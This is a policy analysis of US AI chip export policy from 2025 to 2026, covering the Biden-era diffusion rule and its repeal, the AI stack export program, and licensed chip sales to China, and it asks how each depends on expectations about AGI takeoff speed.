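The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins its case with dangerous uses of AI, citing an intelligence assessment that AI models could help amateurs develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also states that models may keep improving as developers increase their scale, and that in trustworthy hands they could improve health care and education. A government could believe all of this without expecting AGI.

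The rule assumed that computing power largely decides who trains the strongest models, that those models will be the first with dangerous or decisive abilities, and that the next few years matter most. It also assumed that a government can protect and inspect data centers far better at home and in close allies than elsewhere. On these assumptions, the United States should keep the largest data centers in those places, even if that means losing some sales and straining relations with friendly countries.

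People who expect AI to spread over decades can accept several of these steps. Computing power helps decide who is first, even if Chinese companies have kept fairly close with far fewer chips. Smuggling matters whether or not AGI arrives, because a chip that reaches China can help its army and its companies. Guards and cybersecurity make sense for anything valuable. Carnegie gives another reason that doesn't depend on takeoff: the United States should not let a strategic industry move to countries offering subsidies and cheap labor.

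The location limits would also have imposed a fairly small burden, at least at first, because most of the industry was already where BIS wanted it. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than 75 percent in the favored countries as a whole.

The twelve-month delay is much harder to justify without a belief that months matter. A year could cover an entire short takeoff, but it is a small part of the time that businesses will probably take to adopt AI widely. Even if AI never leads to a takeoff, a delay could help if new models become dangerous in specific ways, such as hacking. If only a few trusted companies had such a model for a year, defenders could have time to fix the weaknesses it finds.

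Chinese open-weight models weaken even that middle position. BIS would have spent much diplomatic effort to keep a company in Jakarta from training a model less than a year behind the frontier, when in late 2026 the company could download a Chinese model perhaps seven months behind. The chip quota would still have mattered to someone who expected AI to take over AI research, because the supply of chips would then limit the number of automated researchers.

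CSIS suggests that the Biden administration "may believe" AGI is only two to three years away, which could make losing goodwill in the middle group acceptable. CSIS presents this as an inference about motive. The quota period, from 2025 to 2027, is consistent with it, but BIS planned to review the quotas every year after that, and three years is also a natural choice for a technology that is hard to forecast. Carnegie, which was more sympathetic, describes the premise as major breakthroughs from scale "in the next decade". The evidence shows that BIS put a high value on a one-year lead in training, but not that it expected AGI by 2027.

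### The objections

Several governments objected to being in the middle group. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet they got the same treatment as countries that had no alliance with the United States. The rule also divided the European Union's single market, with Germany in the top group and Poland in the middle one. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

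CSIS thinks BIS may have left some close partners out of the favored group because their export controls were weaker and their territory was easier for smugglers to use. Those are reasonable criteria for a rule about smuggling. Countries could negotiate a bigger quota, but the rule gave them no clear way to join the group.

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD argued that export limits could push some countries to buy AI technology from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI. All three companies sell what BIS wanted to limit, and some other AI companies supported the rule. CSIS, which also opposed it, didn't expect Huawei and other Chinese companies to replace Nvidia soon, because Huawei's chips and the process for making them were one or two generations behind.

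CSIS expected a slower process, in which some middle-group countries would build a "Third Way" of chips, data centers and models good enough to make them less dependent on Washington, though not good enough to lead. It thought even countries that weren't serious competitors in AI could resent the quotas for forbidding them to try.

It also argued that the rule would encourage open models. A developer in the middle group who trained a large closed model on American chips would have its weights subject to American export controls, but could avoid this by publishing them. This would lead to more open models, and China, the most prolific contributor, would gain influence. Few developers in the middle group were close to 10^26 operations, so hardly any would have faced that choice in the first years. But many more companies would have had a reason to prefer open models, because they would not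 have to fear losing access to them.

Chinese open-weight models spread quickly even though BIS never enforced the rule. The rule might have made them spread faster, but withdrawing it did not prevent the spread.

Malaysia would have been the hardest-hit country, according to CSIS. Its data centers had 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 by 2027. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. But SemiAnalysis also projected that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 of those megawatts, or about 18 percent. Malaysia is therefore the best example for both the rule's critics and its supporters, because the rule would have damaged a growing industry in a friendly country, and part of that industry was supplying a Chinese company with computing power.

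The rule would have made it easier for a few countries to import advanced chips. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for any advanced chip since 2023. Under the new rule, they could have imported small amounts without one and applied for larger amounts on known terms. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome that clarity.

### Carnegie's case for keeping tiers

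Carnegie published its analysis on May 8, 2025, five days before the withdrawal. It describes the rule as a compromise among controlling powerful AI, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over countries that might side with either superpower. It argues that each aim would fail if the government pursued it alone.

Requiring licenses for chip exports even to close allies would give the US government more control. But American companies need the electricity available in countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia, and would have to build more slowly without it. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment, might also stop helping to keep that equipment from China. Someone who thinks the United States is in a race to AGI should therefore not want to keep every chip at home.

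If the government cared only about promotion, it would drop restrictions outside the embargoed countries. Smuggling to China would then continue through third countries. Washington would also have nothing left to offer the Gulf states in return for cutting their investments in Chinese AI and chips.

The remaining option was to negotiate with each country separately, but Carnegie doubts that the State and Commerce Departments have enough staff to do this. The Biden administration took months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a wider agreement with the Emirates. Dozens of such negotiations could create a backlog that delays exports even if nobody in Washington wanted to block them.

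Carnegie's main argument for tiers is that smuggling shifts to countries without controls. After BIS restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Controls there would push it elsewhere, and BIS would have to keep adding countries. A general rule for the whole middle group would avoid this. The rule's weakness is that it restricts about a hundred countries because of what happens in a few.

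Carnegie recommended changes that would have met many of the objections. It proposed moving the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland into the favored group, telling other countries that they could earn promotion, giving India a larger quota and dropping the 7 percent limit. These changes would have offended fewer allies, but the rule would still have kept the very largest data centers out of most of the world.

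### May 2025

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, told its officers not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the official reasons were that the rule would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies and harmed relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, said the administration would share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries.

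The announcement did not give a forecast of AGI as a reason for the withdrawal. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made their best-known arguments for market share, and against imminent AGI, between June and September, after the withdrawal. Their views fit the decision and may well have influenced it, but so may ordinary pressure from chipmakers and foreign governments. Donald Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and several governments there wanted chips. Someone who expected AGI in two years could also have supported the withdrawal, on the grounds that the rule was badly designed or that American companies needed foreign power plants.

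BIS published three guidance documents on the same day, all mainly about China. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* (2025) summarizes them:

- Companies that use advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risk penalties under US law. American rules forbid knowingly dealing in goods that involve an export violation, and BIS suspected that Chinese chips did.
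- Companies that let Chinese developers train or run AI models on American chips may need a license, especially if the models could serve military purposes.
- Exporters should watch for listed warning signs that a buyer means to pass chips on, and should check their customers accordingly.

Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the withdrawal as a move from broad licensing to narrower controls based on risk. BIS still aims to stop diversion to China, a goal that has supporters among people who disagree about AGI. It dropped the quotas, whose justification depended much more on the value of a one-year lead.

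### The draft of early 2026

The Commerce Department did not send a draft of the promised replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations until late February 2026, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation." Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, relying on Reuters, describes a system based on the size of each project. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would get quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have to explain their business, get permission before applying and accept American inspectors. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would probably need an agreement between its government and Washington, and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

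CSIS counts one GB300 as about 3.8 H100s, so the draft's top level began at roughly 760,000 H100s. The Biden rule would have capped an approved company from the middle group at 320,000 H100s in 2027. The draft offered a route to clusters more than twice that size in return for money and assurances.

That bargain would seem strange to someone who expected the largest cluster to decide a short contest, because foreign investment in Virginia would not make up for losing control of the cluster. It makes more sense if AI chips are a valuable export and a source of leverage. It was modeled on the licenses for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Similar terms could have roughly doubled the cost of a large data center for European and Asian buyers, who had complained about much milder terms in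 2025.

The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. An American official told Reuters that it had only been an early version. Tom's Hardware thought the likely cause was disagreement within the administration over how to combine security with global market influence.

### The formal repeal

At that point, BIS had promised not to enforce the Biden rule but had not published the legal notice that would remove it. It included the repeal in a different rule, released on November 16, 2026, that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers. There, BIS states that the Biden rule "has never been enforced," according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS scheduled the new rule and the repeal to take effect on November 19, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets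 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The disagreement inside the government continued. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule.

Some lawyers called the result a second version of the old rule (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). Unlike the old rule, it has no general quotas for the middle group and isn't designed to keep friendly countries a year behind. But it adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling. Carnegie had warned in May 2025 that, without a general framework, BIS would end up following smugglers across Asia and perhaps into Latin America.

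## What is the United States trying to gain by exporting its AI stack?

The administration wants foreign governments and businesses to build on American AI stacks and keep buying American technology for years afterwards. An AI stack is the layers of an AI system sold together, from chips and data centers to models, security and applications. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will each sell a stack abroad with government help. The same day, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule that formally repealed the Biden-era chip quotas.

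Supporters of exporting the American AI stack assume that countries that build on American chips and models will stay with them because switching later would cost too much. They also assume that foreign sales will fund the next generation of chips and models, and that countries that don't buy American will turn to Huawei or to Chinese open-weight models. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, wants Washington to establish American technology and standards in treaty allies and undecided countries of the Global South before credible alternatives appear. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, hopes that "flywheel effects", in which each customer makes the product more attractive to the next, could decide the contest with China without a war.

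None of this requires AGI. Someone who expected a decisive takeoff by 2028 would care little whether Brazil still depended on American cloud services in 2035.

### How hard is it to change suppliers?

A buyer is locked in when leaving its supplier would cost more than the buyer would gain. Suppose a health ministry pays $10 million a year for a complete AI system, and a Chinese supplier offers an equivalent one for $7 million. If switching would cost $8 million in new equipment, data transfer and retraining, the ministry would need almost three years to recover the money and may well keep its current supplier. If it could replace only the model, spending $200,000 to save $1 million a year, it would recover the money in about ten weeks.

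The American export program divides an AI stack into five layers, which differ a lot in how hard they are for a customer to replace. The ratings below are rough.

| Layer | What a buyer has to do to switch | Likely lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers, data centers, cloud services | Replace equipment or move stored data, adapt software to other chips | Strong until the equipment wears out or the contract ends |
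| Data pipelines and labeling | Reconnect databases, convert records | Moderate |
| Models | Redirect requests, test the answers again | Weak |
| Security | Check and approve the system again | Moderate |
| Applications | Retrain staff, change procedures | Strong once many people use them |

Many companies accept requests to their models in the same format, so a programmer can often switch an application to another model by changing a few lines of code. Chinese models on OpenRouter rose rapidly to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare, a national security law site. This suggests that customers can switch quickly, though a ministry would probably take longer. Chinese developers could therefore lose customers as fast as American companies can.

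Customers stay with a chip supplier for longer. Programmers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes work. But data centers replace their AI chips every few years, and their owners can then choose a different supplier.

Applications could become harder for customers to replace as AI agents take on more work. An agent that handles a hospital's billing needs access to its records, rules about what it may approve, and staff who know how to check it. A new supplier would have to set all of this up again. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recommends that Washington finance training and technical help abroad as well as computing infrastructure. Training and technical help might do more than hardware to keep customers.

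Foreign governments understand lock-in as well as Washington does, which makes them cautious. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the administration to avoid tying buyers to one vendor and to address their worries about sovereignty. A package that is easy to leave would probably attract more customers but do less to keep them.

### The 5G comparison

Supporters often point to 5G, the mobile networks that operators began building around 2019. Huawei sold good equipment at low prices across much of the world, often with loans from Chinese state banks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026) uses Chinese telecom networks as an example of how training and contracts make a supplier harder to leave over time.

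Huawei's 4G sales did help it sell 5G equipment, because most early 5G networks ran through an operator's existing 4G equipment and it was easiest to buy both from the same company. But in July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the new networks by two to three years. A rich and determined country could replace Huawei, but many poorer countries kept it.

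The 5G comparison fits data centers much better than models. A mobile operator has radio equipment on thousands of masts, and all of it has to work together, so it is harder to replace than a model, which is a file or an online service.

The American position is also different this time. No American company was a major maker of mobile network equipment, and the United States still relies on Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung for it, as CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* points out. The first Trump administration could mainly urge other countries to avoid Chinese suppliers, which it did through its Clean Network initiative. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* treats that initiative, which promoted trusted suppliers and proposed to back them with financing, as a forerunner of the AI program. In AI, American companies already lead in chips, cloud services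 and models, so Washington has American products to promote and less reason to fear that a few early Chinese sales will decide which country's technology prevails.

Christopher Cytera of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, makes a different point about 5G. He says Huawei developed polar codes, which correct transmission errors, by hiring the right academics and spending large amounts of state money. If Huawei owes its position to research as much as to early sales, a large American market share today won't stop a well-funded Chinese company from competing later.

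### Who pays for the next generation?

Matthew Mittelsteadt, quoted in a Reason magazine article against export limits, said that companies cut off from foreign markets would lack the revenue for research and start to fall behind. This argument about scale is most convincing for models, which cost a great deal to train and much less to supply to one more customer. It is less convincing for chips while they are scarce, because a foreign order then mostly replaces a domestic one.

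The goals of raising revenue and gaining influence also favor selling to different customers. Companies in Germany and Japan can pay for the best models, but they would buy plenty of American AI without encouragement from Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended concentrating government help on cloud services and models in a few emerging markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Sales there would do more to limit Chinese influence but, for now, would pay for much less research.

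### Is the alternative Chinese?

Huawei and other Chinese competitors have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that China is developing its own full stack, from chips to applications. A former White House and State Department official wrote in The Cipher Brief that most countries want AI that is good enough, simple to install and compatible with the systems they already have, and that DeepSeek lets China offer this. If so, having the best model wins fewer foreign customers than American companies tend to assume.

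But few buyers have to choose one country's whole stack. A company in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on American chips in an American cloud. A government can buy from several countries so that none of them can cut it off.

Washington has given foreign buyers a reason to avoid depending only on American AI. In mid-2026 the US government shut off access to Anthropic's latest models and restored it after 18 days, according to a Lawfare article. A foreign hospital that relied on those models would have needed a replacement at once. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites industry sources who said that restrictions on one company can affect the other parts of a stack. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes India as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington's export policy has become less predictable.

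So the third premise holds best in countries where Huawei is already bidding for a data center or a government cloud. Elsewhere, American companies would probably keep some layers of the stack and lose others even without a promoted package, and the package may change that only a little.

### The Gulf deals

The clearest test of these ideas came from outside the export program. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That would take roughly a quarter of the country's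 economic output every year, so the figure is safer to read as a goal than as a planned budget.

The Emirates' removal of Huawei equipment is good evidence that American chips can displace a Chinese supplier, but it is also evidence against strong lock-in. If the Emirates could remove Huawei's equipment to get better chips, a future customer could remove American equipment for the same reason. Washington had influence because it could withhold scarce chips, and that influence will weaken if Chinese companies learn to make comparable ones in large numbers.

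The sale did little to increase scale. If the chips were GB300s, they had about as much processing power as 133,000 H100s, by CSIS's conversion. At CSIS's price for the H100, that would be worth around $3.3 billion, a small amount compared with the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centers.

### The order and the program

The export policy began with the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The plan directed the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for friends and allies, MeriTalk reported. The plan defined the full stack as hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Washington would offer these packages to countries that joined "America's AI Alliance" while tightening export controls on adversaries, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

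On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls AI a technology that will define growth and security "for decades to come." The order commits the United States both to leading in frontier AI and to spreading American AI worldwide, without ranking the two. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and told other agencies to support it with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The order limited all of this to money Congress had already provided.

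The rollout was delayed and sometimes confused, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Companies could not apply until April 1, 2026, more than five months after the 90-day deadline. Commerce published the detailed terms in the Federal Register (2026) that month.

Applicants form a consortium of companies that together cover all five layers. An American company must lead it as the "anchor member". The group names at least one target country or region, describes its foreign competition there, and explains who would build, own and run the system. The group doesn't need a buyer, and a customer may buy only some of the layers.

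Several conditions concern where the technology comes from:

- Commerce presumes that a package meets its standard for American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. It can still accept a package that falls short.
- Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An American company can satisfy this by adapting and supporting someone else's open-weight model, as long as the developer isn't from a country of concern, a legal category that includes China.
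- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be from a country of concern.

The hardware standard could be difficult to meet because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips. If chips made up 60 percent of a package's hardware costs and counted as entirely foreign, American content could be at most 40 percent, short of the required 51 percent.

The Commerce Department made one large concession to foreign governments that want a role for their own industry. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" can supply the models or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. For example, a French company could supply the model in a package for France. American suppliers of the other layers would still benefit, but France would get a French model where supporters hoped to see an American one.

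*America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, argues that the program should also cover telecom equipment and accept more risk in its financing. Huawei can sell a government the network and the data center together. An American consortium may mention telecommunications in its proposal, but the five required layers don't include it.

### What selection brings

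Commerce puts the chosen packages on a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licenses, and priority consideration for federal financing. Faster review could help a good deal in Indonesia and Brazil. Both are on Carnegie's list of markets that Washington should court, and BIS's November rule imposed new license requirements on both.

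A place on the menu doesn't guarantee a license, a loan or any particular kind of diplomatic help. The foreign customer can choose someone else, and Commerce can support a rival consortium or a company outside the program.

### Applications, but no announced buyers

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded expectations. But according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), former Commerce officials told Politico that the department had expected far more. Without a target published in advance, there is no way to tell who was right.

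On November 16, Commerce approved 33 consortia, or 42 percent of the applications, under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program. By the department's timetable, a complete application filed on the last day should have received an answer in September. According to Free Press Journal, the 33 consortia have only 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, because several companies lead more than one.

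Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, leads one of the consortia. Its package runs on its own cloud architecture in the United States, uses its subsidiary Informatica to manage data, and offers AI agents built on models from Salesforce and other companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Much of this is office software that customers rent over the internet, so a buyer would not necessarily get its own data center.

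The November announcement named sellers but no foreign buyer. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Commerce would designate more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions". Commerce had given foreign companies nearly the same title in April.

On November 30 the Department of Commerce was due to open a second route, for "on-demand" consortia that form around a specific foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires, according to the department's *AI Consortia* page. This suits smaller customers better. The Institute for Progress had warned in *America's AI Exports Program* that data-center-scale packages would exclude many developing countries, which might then give Chinese competitors a foothold.

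### The State Department's trade program

The State Department works with allies on AI supply chains through the Pax Silica partnership. The America First Policy Institute, in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, describes Pax Silica and the exports program as the administration's two programs for exporting and securing AI. On August 12, 2026, the department announced that it would seek to commit up to $50 million to a platform for certifying where semiconductors, critical minerals and AI equipment come from, so that partner countries can ship them faster. The platform will begin with a pilot for Panama's ports and customs agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

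At CSIS's price, $50 million would buy about 2,000 H100s. The project could make it harder to pass off smuggled goods as legitimate and might save exporters some time. It gives foreign governments no direct reason to choose American AI.

### Would the deals happen anyway?

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) accept the program's strategic logic but warn that it could merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Commerce announces ten sales and eight would have happened without the program, it has added only two, though all ten could be presented as successes.

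Consensus Drift predicts that companies will move toward easy markets, and that officials and well-connected businesses will push the program toward deals they already favor. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its consortium may find customers that the company would have missed, but Salesforce doesn't obviously need the government's help to find customers abroad.

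Commerce's April terms, which came before the criticism, are the nearest thing to an official answer. Commerce said there that an application would generally have a stronger case if customers in the target market wanted AI and if American involvement could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. That is close to what the critics want, but Commerce also set no limit on the number of packages, declined to rank them and kept the freedom to approve them for any market. CNAS suggests the stricter standard of spending public money only on strategically important exports that private companies would not have delivered by themselves.

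The on-demand route makes the problem worse, because a consortium that applies with a specific opportunity may already be close to a sale, but it also makes the problem easier to check. Commerce could ask whether a Chinese company is bidding, what it has offered, and what the American group can't do without help, then publish the answers once the deal closes. A loan guarantee that helped an American group beat a Huawei offer in Nairobi would be good evidence for the program, while another Microsoft data center in Tokyo would be very weak evidence.

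## Should Chinese companies be allowed to use American AI chips?

The export program leaves out China, whose companies would be among the biggest foreign buyers of American chips if both governments let them buy freely. Beliefs about AI divide American strategists more sharply over these sales than over any other policy. Those who expect a short takeoff think that selling chips to Alibaba gives a rival research capacity when it matters most, while those who expect AI to spread over decades may think it wins a customer who would otherwise buy from Huawei.

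Chinese companies can get this computing power by buying American chips, renting them in someone else's data center, or designing their own and paying a foreign factory to make them. The US government has restricted purchases since October 2022, and in November 2026 it tightened its limits on renting and foreign manufacturing.

### The case for denial

People who want to keep the chips from China rely on four claims:

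- Computing power limits how good a model a company can train and how many experiments it can run.
- Chinese factories can't soon make enough good chips to replace the American ones.
- Washington can stop most American chips from reaching Chinese companies by other routes.
- The delay this causes is worth the lost sales.

The value of the delay depends almost entirely on takeoff speed. Suppose denying Chinese companies the chips lengthened China's lag from seven months to twelve. In a one-year takeoff, the United States would finish its takeoff as China began. If AI takes about eighteen years to spread through American firms, as the Census figures suggest, the extra five months would be about 2 percent of that time.

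The effect of computing power on research also depends on takeoff. Copying has helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier with far fewer chips, but it would help them less once AI did most of the research.

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, frames the issue as a race. In a March statement (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), he said AI chips were already shaping the fighting in Ukraine and Iran and would affect decisions about nuclear weapons, including "whose AI can improve faster".

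### The case for sale

Supporters of sales also make four claims:

- Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will come to depend on them, which gives Washington influence.
- The revenue pays for research on the next generation of American chips.
- If Washington refuses to sell, the money goes to Huawei, which becomes a stronger rival in China and elsewhere.
- Chinese companies can't do much harm with the chips in the meantime.

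Supporters rarely defend the last claim at length. The Trump administration says the chips it lets China buy are generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 has about 3.4 times the processing power of the older H200, so 340,000 H200s have about as much as 100,000 B300s. The H200s would use more electricity, but China has plenty of it.

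In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues for chip sales by comparing chips to satellites. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules, and a European manufacturer began to sell satellites without American parts. Tiahrt argues against repeating this with chips. The comparison fits sales to third countries better than sales to China, because a satellite buyer could get an equivalent product from Europe, but a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia or AMD has no equally good foreign supplier.

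Dependence on American chips takes years to develop, and Washington could use it only by threatening to cut off future supplies. It couldn't take back chips already in Chinese data centers. If takeoff came in 2028, a company that had bought 100,000 H200s in 2026 could use them throughout the takeoff.

| Claim | Made for | Does it depend on takeoff speed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power limits research | Denial | Partly; it matters more once AI does the research |
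| China can't soon replace the chips | Denial | Yes; it is plausible for two years and doubtful for twenty |
| Washington can close other routes | Denial | No |
| A delay of months is worth the cost | Denial | Yes, almost entirely |
| Buyers become dependent | Sale | Yes; dependence needs years to form |
| Revenue pays for better chips | Sale | Partly; a new generation takes years to develop |
| Refusal strengthens Huawei | Sale | Yes; the damage builds up over many years |
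| Chinese use does little harm meanwhile | Sale | Yes; it is hardest to believe if takeoff is near |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, sets out some of the same disagreement in *U.S. Export Controls and China* without choosing a side. It also notes that Beijing already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies once Chinese ones can compete. If so, Chinese companies would depend on Nvidia only until Beijing thought it could do without American chips.

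### Reasons that don't depend on takeoff

People who think adoption will decide the contest can also support denying China chips, because AI needs chips to run as well as to train. If a Chinese cloud company can't buy more, each new hospital or factory that wants an AI agent competes with existing customers and the company's own researchers for the chips it has. So a strategist who thinks AGI is decades away could still support denial for fear that Chinese factories will use AI better than American ones. The argument is weaker if Jeffrey Ding is right that a shortage of skilled people limits adoption more than a shortage of equipment does, but stronger if AI agents take over the work of adapting AI to each business.

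Military use is another reason to restrict chip sales, and it doesn't depend on AGI. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses disputed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but still warned that better access to American chips could greatly help Beijing's military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

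Because AI chips are scarce, Americans have a reason to object to selling them to Chinese companies even if they don't care what China does. The same is true of sales to the Gulf.

Someone who expects a short takeoff could also favor some sales because, by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a government that thinks it is nearly level with its rival has less reason to attack the rival's data centers. But selling chips to make China feel safer would be a big gamble for anyone who thinks the winner could dominate the loser, which may be why few people propose it.

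### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its chip limits in 2023. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but its memory was faster. That made it poor for training large models but good for running them, so its sales helped AI adoption in China more than frontier research there.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. Nvidia had sold about $4.6 billion worth in that quarter before the ban. The administration reversed itself in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in return for licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

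China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about supposed security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

That December, Trump went much further and approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power and is good for training. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would deny such licenses and replaced it with a review of each case. The conditions, as the Federal Register text states them, include these:

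- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers.
- Orders for China can't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited users can't get remote access.

A US laboratory also had to test the chips before export. These conditions protected American supply and addressed military use. They did much less to ease worries about a short takeoff, because a company could meet all of them and still train the strongest model it could.

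The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on November 19, 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. According to the committee, BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approvals, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

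The Biden rule's quota would have let India import about 50,000 H100s over three years. BIS approved more than seventeen times as many H200-class chips for China in six months.

Almost none of the approved chips arrived. About ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received an H200. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that a very small number had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Neither government has published total deliveries. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and nearby markets in the three months to October 2026.

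Two years of argument about the H20 and H200 have led to large licenses but very small sales. As a result, opponents of sales can't point to a Chinese model that approved H200s made possible, and supporters can't point to any new dependence on American chips.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of chips

Tiahrt credits Huawei with 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000, but he doesn't name his source. The count doesn't reflect the chips' quality, and CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was one or two generations behind.

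If each Huawei chip had half the processing power of an H200, the 572,000 would equal 286,000 H200s. BIS approved about three times that number of chips over roughly the same period. Delivering all of them would have roughly quadrupled the supply of advanced chips from these two sources, which supports the claim that China can't soon replace the American chips it might buy.

If Huawei's output kept doubling every year, its half-year production would match those approvals in a little over a year and a half. That is a long and valuable gap to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but someone thinking about 2045 would see it as brief and have good reason to worry about helping Huawei find customers.

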